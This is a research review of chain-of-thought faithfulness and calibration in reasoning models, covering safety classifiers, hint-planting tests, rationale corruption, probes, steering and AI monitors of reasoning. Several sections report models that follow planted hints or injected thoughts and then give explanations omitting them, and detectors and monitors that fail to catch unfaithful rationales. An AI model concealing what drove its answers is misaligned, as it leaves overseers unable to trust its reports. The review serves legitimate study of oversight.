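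With reasoning, this classifier scored higher than Na's 2B direct classifier, ResponseGuard, on harmful prompts (F1 of 78.7 versus 75.9), but slightly lower on harmful responses (76.6 versus 77.3). ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of about 10 seconds, fast enough to check an answer after every sentence as another model writes it. Used this way, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, far above a 1% limit. Removing the reasoning lets the developer choose a stricter threshold, but the developer still has to do so and accept lower recall.

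Direct classifiers can make confident errors too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often safety classifiers were wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate direct classifiers in the test, made many such errors, while the paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, made fewer. Neither classifier writes a rationale, so the training method and the way a developer computes the score matter even without written reasoning.

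### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Someone who reads "90% confident" needs the number itself to be accurate, and researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps with this.

The strongest evidence that it does comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and asked each model to choose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. The two versions were almost equally accurate (72.7% and 71.8%), so better answers don't explain the improvement.

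The ordinary models also wrote out steps before answering, so the study compares two styles of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning. The cleanest comparison would be Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off, but the published results for thinking mode match those of another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set is probably a copying error. Without the six comparisons between these modes, the reasoning models still did better in 27 of the remaining 30.

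*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, were usually overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Mei and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of those two models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

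Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can lock a model into an early mistake and make it more confident. Their evidence is weak. They asked Llama models 47 trick questions and could use only 42% of the responses. Llama-3.1-8B was also less overconfident with the most reasoning, when its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 25 points, than without reasoning, when the gap was 49 points. The reported calibration errors can't be right, because the error without reasoning is given as 0.044 and calibration error can't be smaller than this gap, which was 0.49.

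Much of the disagreement probably comes from task differences. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. If reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, its calibration error falls from 0.30 to 0.15, even though it is no better at recognising its own mistakes. If reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged and raises stated confidence to 95%, calibration gets worse. This fits the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA, as well as the results of *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in scientific statements. Its overestimate on climate statements grew from 6% to 21.3% as the thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. The experts' judgments depend on evidence that the model may not be able to reconstruct by thinking longer.

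The amount of reasoning also matters. Yoon and colleagues compared models with different styles of reasoning, while Mei and colleagues increased the effort of models that already reasoned. Some reasoning could improve stated confidence on average, but more reasoning makes it worse once accuracy stops rising.

The choice of confidence measure can reverse the result even for one model on the same examples, as it did for QwQ-32B in the Apple study. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be less useful for a strict filter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that it was better calibrated for every content moderation model tested, but the models could choose only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Average calibration error can also hide large errors on harmless items, which are the source of false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730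 on harmless ones.

Reasoning saturates token probabilities in some models but not others. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. The probabilities collapsed towards one answer in gpt-oss and Magistral, but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, whose rationales considered several options. Yaldiz and colleagues had found severe saturation in smaller Qwen3 models, so the task and prompt may matter as much as the model family. Of the four measures Müller and colleagues tested on long responses, only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. This measure would be too coarse on its own for a 1% false-alarm limit, because ten samples can produce only 11 different scores.

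## Experiments that alter the reasoning text

To test which parts of a model's written reasoning affect its decision, researchers keep the question the same and alter the text. If the decision depends on a step, deleting that step or adding an error to it should change the decision, or at least the model's confidence in it. Switching reasoning on and off shows only whether the text as a whole affects the decision.

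In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran four tests of this kind on multiple-choice questions, and later studies have adapted them:

- **Truncation:** cut the rationale off partway and ask for the answer.
- **Inserted error:** put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the rationale but keep its meaning. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader couldn't see.
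- **Filler:** replace the rationale with a row of dots. If accuracy holds up, the model needed only the extra computation and not the content.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, and replacing it with dots did no better than having the model answer directly. Truncating the reasoning or inserting errors into it changed many answers on some tasks and few on others. On most tasks, larger models changed their answers less often, which Lanham and colleagues took as a sign of less faithful reasoning.

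### What an unchanged answer can mean

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its rationale. The remaining text may be enough to support the answer, as with overlapping findings in the medical exam questions. The model may also reconstruct the missing part from the question, which is still in the prompt. A changed answer can be misleading too, because unusual text may cause the model to make errors or reply in a format that the scoring program can't read.

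Altering one sentence can also miss a dependence on the whole text, like the one Yaldiz and colleagues found when they swapped entire rationales.

### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including film reviews, news topics, school mathematics and medical exams. They deleted each sentence of a rationale in turn and asked the model to answer the question again, given the remaining sentences. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity".

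Necessity was low for most general-purpose models. GPT-5.4's was 0.1% on film reviews and 8.8% on mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6-R's was 1.7% on medical questions, 93.4% of which it answered correctly. By contrast, o4-mini's necessity was about 88% on both reviews and mathematics, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had necessities of 91% and 93% on mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty call low-necessity reasoning decorative and high-necessity reasoning genuine, and attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

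The low figures are weak evidence that models ignore their reasoning. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that nearly all made the same point, so deleting one left the label well supported. The paper rejects this explanation, arguing that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. But this reverses the paper's own inequality, in which k independent lines limit necessity to at most 1/k. A necessity of 0.1% is therefore consistent with any number of lines up to 1,000, and two lines that are each sufficient for the label could bring it to zero.

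A further experiment fits the redundancy explanation, since individual sentences mattered more when they carried different evidence. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short reviews with either one cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three of the models whose reasoning was supposedly decorative, necessity was 3% to 18% with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues.

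The high figures for o4-mini are doubtful for another reason. On film reviews, shuffling the sentences of its reasoning changed the answer 91% of the time. When o4-mini was given the review with only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original label 1.6% of the time, although guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. The most likely explanation is that many replies contained no label that the scoring program could read, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the output limit. The study had a scoring error elsewhere too. When the researchers corrected the program that read Claude's answers on news topics, the measured necessity of Claude's reasoning fell from 73% to 3.5%.

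The paper classes Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking reinforcement learning training because of how the model behaved in the tests, so Grok-4 can't count as independent support for the claim about that training.

### Corrupting a step

Confidence can reveal effects too small to change an answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the margin M, the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of the best wrong one. They corrupted one step, cut everything after it, and calculated the percentage by which the margin fell:

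NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A negative value means that the model favoured the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. The researchers also divide both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.

They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, true-or-false logic problems and school mathematics, with 100 examples of each. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both had an average NLDD above 96. On the logic problems, the averages were 84.3 for Llama, 20.6 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma still answered 99% of the logic problems correctly.

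Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning had no effect on its final prediction. In most cases it did not affect the label, but it did affect the model's confidence, since the margin changed by about half. The reasoning does not seem to have helped Gemma.

The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of an error from that of missing text. In a mathematics problem, the steps after the corrupted one usually include the final calculation. Cutting them would lower the margin even if the researchers had introduced no error, so the scores above 96 don't show how much the models relied on the corrupted step. The same problem affects the paper's "reasoning horizon", the point 70% to 85% of the way through a rationale where corruption does the most damage. Ye and colleagues suggest that the steps after this point contribute little.

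### Letting the model repair the text

In the two previous studies, the researchers altered the text and then asked for an answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) instead gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem, either correct or altered, and asked them to finish it, so the text they wrote would show any corrections. They tested 100 problems for each of five alterations.

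A wrong calculation lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 18.0 points. Changing the units, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered it by 8.6 points, though some questions had no specified unit for the answer. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered it by 2.8 points, missing steps by 2.2 and irrelevant additions by 0.4.

The effect of a wrong calculation depended heavily on the model. The table shows accuracy for seven of the 13.

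| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with a wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the supplied text included the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated the value as 33 and reached the right total. Mistral Large also used 33, but never identified the error. In another problem, the error was 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini carried the 54 forward and got the wrong answer. Gemini's answer was right because the model had checked the text, but a researcher who looked only at final answers might conclude that Gemini, unlike GPT-4o-mini, had ignored it.

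Altered text can also change an answer indirectly. In a problem about doing five more squats each day, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal added that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase grew, and answered 60 instead of 45 without adopting the false sum.

These results may not fully apply to a model's own reasoning, because the models were finishing a solution supplied in the prompt and may check such text more carefully than text they have just written. The problems also required a number rather than a choice among options, so errors were easier to detect, by recalculating, than they would be in a relevance judgment.

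### Inserting new reasoning

Instead of damaging a rationale, researchers can add a new argument and see whether the model follows it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Thought Injection, a method that places a synthetic snippet inside the model's reasoning rather than a hint in the question. Across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, the snippets reliably changed the outputs. This is direct evidence that the reasoning text can influence a reasoning model's answers.

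They then asked the models to explain the changed answers. For the most extreme hints, the models did not mention the injected text more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons. An explanation written afterwards can therefore be unfaithful even when the earlier reasoning affected the answer.

Hao and colleagues also found that internal activity associated with sycophancy and deception was strong during these explanations. This is consistent with deliberate concealment but doesn't establish it, because a model may be unable to tell inserted text from its own. Many chat systems also delete a model's reasoning before the next turn, so a model questioned then would have no record of the inserted text to report.

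### Training on correct and incorrect reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning in a model's training data. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on question-answering data where the final answer was always correct but the reasoning was either correct or incorrect.

One dataset, CoTemp QA, asks about events that overlap in time, such as where else a man worked while employed at Haigazian University in 1965–66. The correct reasoning named the relation between the events ("during") and cited the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program could check both parts. The incorrect reasoning gave the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, followed by the right answer. The other datasets were MARCO, which has real web queries, and bAbI, which has simple reading puzzles.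 The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

| Dataset and model | Trained on answers only | Trained with correct reasoning | Trained with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
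| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct reasoning produced better answers than training on incorrect reasoning in four of the seven comparisons, but training on answers alone beat training on correct reasoning in five. The paper presents the 8B model as confirming its results for smaller models, although on the same dataset the smaller models did better with incorrect reasoning and the 8B model did worse with it.

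Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the form of the reasoning without using its meaning. But training on incorrect reasoning didn't always make models write incorrect reasoning. On CoTemp, the smaller Llama model still cited the right fact 73.6% of the time, compared with 79.4% after training on correct reasoning. bAbI offers a cleaner comparison, because models trained on incorrect reasoning never cited the right facts there. Qwen did no worse on bAbI than after training on correct reasoning, while Llama scored 8.2 points lower. The harm from training on incorrect reasoning seems to vary even between two small models on the same puzzles.

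The paper's best-known figure is that correct reasoning led to a correct answer in only 28% of test cases. This describes what the trained models wrote during testing, not their overall accuracy or the effect of training on correct reasoning. The paper doesn't show how the figure was calculated. It could be the share of all cases in which the reasoning and the answer were both correct, or the share of cases with correct reasoning in which the answer was also correct. Only the second would show how reliable an answer is after correct reasoning. If a model's reasoning is correct on 40 of 100 problems, and its answer is also correct on 28 of those, the first share is 28% and the second is 70%.

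A single average would also hide large differences between datasets. For the smaller Llama model, the reported rate of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer was 51.8% on CoTemp, 94.8% on MARCO and 5.5% on bAbI. The MARCO figure can't be a share of all problems, because the model answered 33.7% of them correctly. If these are shares of the cases with correct reasoning, the model went on to answer correctly in about 48%, 5% and 95% of those cases, respectively. MARCO's answers are free text, so strict matching of the wording may partly explain the 5%.

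Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct reasoning was statistically associated with correct answers. They found no significant association and concluded that the two were independent, but a non-significant result can't prove independence. They ran the test only on models trained with incorrect reasoning, where one would expect little connection.

### The most useful training text was the hardest to read

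In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), the same researchers compared the rule-based reasoning with three other kinds of training text: full rationales from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those rationales, and explanations written afterwards. Training on the full rationales produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The correct rule-based reasoning was among the worst for accuracy.

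They then asked 100 people to rate the texts on a scale from 1 to 5, with 25 people assigned to each kind. Higher is better in the first two rows of the table, and lower is better in the last two.

| Rating | Full R1 rationale | Summary | Later explanation | Correct rule-based reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
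| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The text that trained the best models was therefore the least interpretable to readers. The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably means, since a median of 25 people's ratings would rarely be a number like 3.31.

The gap between R1 and rule-based reasoning is large, but the sample is narrow. All participants were recruited online in the United States, most had a degree, and everyone saw the same five examples from CoTemp. Length may explain much of the difference, because R1 rationales could be several hundred words long, while the rule-based reasoning was usually two sentences. Participants also rated "faithfulness", but they did so by judging whether the reasoning had gaps and matched the facts provided, so these ratings measure plausibility and apparent validity instead.

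### When training on rationales helps

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without rationales on 18 tasks. For each task, they trained LLaMA-2-7B on rationales from GPT-3.5, keeping only those that led to the correct answer. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems and also improved it on science exams, but they lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Other models, including Qwen-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, also lost accuracy on some tasks.

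Training on rationales gave better calibration than training on answers alone on 12 of the 18 tasks. Across the five tasks with the largest gains, average expected calibration error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training on rationales. Changes in calibration closely followed changes in accuracy (correlation 0.97), which is partly to be expected if the answer-only models were nearly always confident.

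Zhu and colleagues found that rationales helped more on harder tasks, and fitted a line to predict the size of the gain based on a model's accuracy after answer-only training. The published equation has a positive slope, but the slope must be negative to match their finding. With that correction, rationales should help when answer-only accuracy is below about 84%. This threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from 18 tasks and one older model.

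To find out why rationales sometimes lower accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless tokens of the same length, much like Lanham's filler test. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training, so the rationales' content had caused the losses. They also examined 100 cases in which the rationale-trained model was wrong and the answer-only model was right. The reasoning was illogical or off topic in 75 cases, merely restated the question in 23, and contradicted the final answer in only two.

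These models followed their reasoning even when it was bad, whereas some of those trained by Bhambri and colleagues seem to have answered without using theirs. A difference in the training data may explain this. The rationales Zhu and colleagues used always led to the correct answer, so a model could learn to rely on them. The incorrect reasoning in Bhambri and colleagues' data pointed away from the answer, so a model would do better in training by answering from the passage instead.

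## Influences and early decisions that the text does not report

Altering a rationale can show whether the decision depends on it, but not whether the rationale omits other influences on the decision. To look for omissions, researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it. They also compare the model's text with its internal activity.

### The planted-hint test

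The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue towards a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to that option.
4. Check whether the rationale credits the cue.

The share of switched answers whose rationales credit the cue is the acknowledgement rate, which many papers simply call faithfulness.

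In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and leaked grading code. They also corrected for answers that would have switched anyway. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, and adding a hint moves 20 answers to the hinted option and 10 to the two remaining options. If chance switches spread evenly, about 5 of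 the 20 were due to chance and 15 to the hint. If 6 rationales credit the hint, the raw rate is 6/20, or 30%, and the normalised rate is 6/15, or 40%. In general,

normalised rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) · p))

where n is the number of options, p is the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, and q is the share that switch to another option. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

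### The same test on newer models

Anthropic later wrote in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that the test had stopped being informative because recent models rarely used the hints. A 2026 replication across thirty models found that all of them still used hints. Newer Claude models followed hints less than those in the original study, but much more than the system cards suggested. The type of hint strongly affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a wrong answer because a user suggested it, but it did so in 24% of cases when a black square marked that answer, and even more often when leaked grading code indicated it.

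All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. The test creates part of this gap. A correct hint can switch an answer only if the model was wrong the first time, and models often get such questions right on a second attempt without any hint, so some switches to the correct answer happen by chance. Anthropic's correction doesn't account for this because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly. When the replication dropped every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points, but all thirty models still had a gap. The gap probably also arises because a model can often find a valid argument for a correct answer and so doesn't need to cite the hint, while for a wrong answer the hint may be the best reason available.

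OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the models may have mentioned the hints in text that the summaries omit.

In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the Anthropic study, for reasons that remain unclear. It also appeared much more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 graded its reasoning. When the older Claude 3 Opus graded the same responses, the acknowledgement rate was close to the original 39%, so the choice of grader probably explains much of the difference in apparent faithfulness.

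### How the grader changes the rate

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, directly tested the effect of the grader. Three graders each assessed the rationales from 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The first searched for phrases such as "professor suggested". The second ran the same search and sent any rationale without a match to three AI judges. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage of rationales that each grader counted as acknowledging the hint.

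| Grader | All cases | Professor's opinion | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 74.4 | 96.8 | 91.6 | 97.5 |
| Phrase search, then AI judges | 82.6 | 97.3 | 94.8 | 98.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7 | 53.9 | 74.8 | 68.3 |

The choice of grader also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the second grader and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader.

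The graders disagreed most about rationales that mentioned a hint but did not say it influenced the answer. A model might write that the professor suggested B, analyse the chemistry, and conclude that it "also" arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents its conclusion as independent of the hint. For hints about a professor's opinion, the second grader found an acknowledgement in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened twice.

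Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems more appropriate here because these answers changed when the hint appeared, which casts doubt on any claim of independence. But each case includes only one response given with the hint and one given without it, so some answers may have changed for other reasons.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same models, compared how often they acknowledged different types of hint, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The number of parameters active per token explained little of the difference between models.

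By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may omit the hint only because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

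### What an omitted hint means

A rationale that omits a hint might be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have confused incomplete rationales with false ones, since any short text has to leave out much of a model's computation.

Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let x be the question and c the model's rationale for it. Let x_h be the question with a hint, and c_h the rationale that the model writes after seeing the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then on average over questions

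direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how a rationale written under a hint's influence changes the model's answer when the hint itself is removed from the question. With a hint about a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly different from zero for three small models on all three datasets tested, although the rationales didn't credit the professor. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The rationales therefore influenced the answers and didn't only justify them afterward.

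An explanation that affects a model's decision could still mislead a reader. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided chemical argument for option B, and that argument leads it to choose B. A reader wouldn't learn from the argument that the model would have argued for another option without the professor's opinion.

The AI grader in this study was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the rationales that the researchers had labeled as crediting a hint, so some rationales counted as omitting the hint may have mentioned it.

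Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one would credit the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, that chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses. They interpret the increase as evidence that single rationales are incomplete, but more attempts raise the chance of at least one success whatever the cause. If each response has a 13% chance of crediting the hint, 16 independent responses have an 89% chance of including at least one that does.

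### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Models can also be influenced by things nobody planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such influences by asking 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. In each pair, the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

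When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked the reverse, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered "no" 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. Each argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the model applied a different standard in each.

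Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

By this count, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These figures don't estimate how many rationales are unfaithful overall, because the conditions are strict and apply to pairs of questions. They are also sensitive to ambiguous wording. In earlier versions of the study, which filtered out ambiguous questions less effectively, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

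Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. With the smaller budget, it often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no".

Some contradictions might instead arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls the wrong release date and reasons correctly from it, the rationale is invalid but may be faithful. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs changed the stated facts but not the argument, so differences in recall could explain them. Another 18% changed the argument but not the facts, as in the river example. Those pairs are better evidence that a preference for one answer shaped the reasoning.

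### Detectors that fail on wrong answers

Someone reading a single rationale has no planted hint or reversed question to compare it with. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested whether automated detectors could find unfaithful rationales without such comparisons. Their data came from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which has human labels for about 1,300 rationales from four models. A rationale counts as unfaithful in the benchmark if the model wrote it to justify an answer it had already settled on, or if its steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or answer.

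Of the rationales that people labelled unfaithful, 69% accompanied wrong answers. Answer correctness alone therefore identified unfaithful rationales with an AUC of about 0.70, which matched or beat every automated metric except an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows AUC on 633 rationales from two open models.

| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step deletion, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
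| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Like Basu and Chakraborty's test, the step-deletion metric removes one step at a time. It treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of a faithful rationale, but on correct answers the changes tended to be larger for unfaithful rationales. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that is justifying a given answer depends more on the rationale's text. Reversing the metric makes it moderately useful on correct answers, but no automated metric, including this one, did detectably better than chance on wrong answers.

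The labels are questionable because people assigned them from the text, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness can't be judged from the text. The annotators could probably also see whether each answer was right, which may have made them more suspicious of rationales for wrong answers.

To avoid relying on annotators, Angdembay and colleagues also collected cases where a model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one when given a hint, but its rationale didn't mention the hint. Step deletion again did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These labels are imperfect too, since the models solved 59% of the problems on another attempt without the hint.

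### Reading early decisions from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To test for an early decision, researchers record the activations partway through a rationale and train a probe to predict the final answer. If the probe succeeds before the text reveals the answer, the activations already contain information about it.

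Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They stopped each rationale at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe combined activations from all the text so far, giving more weight to the most informative tokens.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another AI model, the monitor, read the unfinished rationale and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

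On MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

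On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the monitor's accuracy rose faster than the probe's by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's text lagged behind its activations even on GPQA's harder questions.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident. A model may lean strongly towards an answer and still usefully check it, so the word's suggestion of pretence may be misleading. The monitor could detect an answer only once the text indicated one, so it would lag behind the probe whenever a model reviewed the options before stating a conclusion. Stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's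 accuracy, which is better evidence than this lag that much of the text was unnecessary.

In other cases, the text and the probe's prediction changed together. On a question about Python syntax, the probe predicted one answer until DeepSeek-R1 wrote about a difference between two versions of the language, and then both switched. The model backtracked or reconsidered in 4.5% of steps in rationales where the probe was not confident throughout, compared with 2.0% where it was. This supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which is that such steps occur almost exclusively where the probe's predictions shift substantially. Whether these steps came before or after changes in the probe's predictions varied with the model, the dataset and the time window.

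### Steering a decision

Decoding an answer from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses that information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on decisions about whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service.

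Before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B generated their first reasoning token, a probe predicted whether they would call a tool with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks. However, the probe may have detected a property of the request instead of a decision. For example, if no available tool fits the request, a probe can predict that the model won't call one just by detecting the mismatch.

The steering experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average for cases without a call, and used the difference as a direction, v. They then changed the model's activations h to

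h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes against a call. With the strongest setting on one benchmark, this made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, and stopped it in 49% of cases where it would have. GLM-Z1-9B was harder to steer on that benchmark (21% and 11%) but easier on the other (79% and 58%). A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the model.

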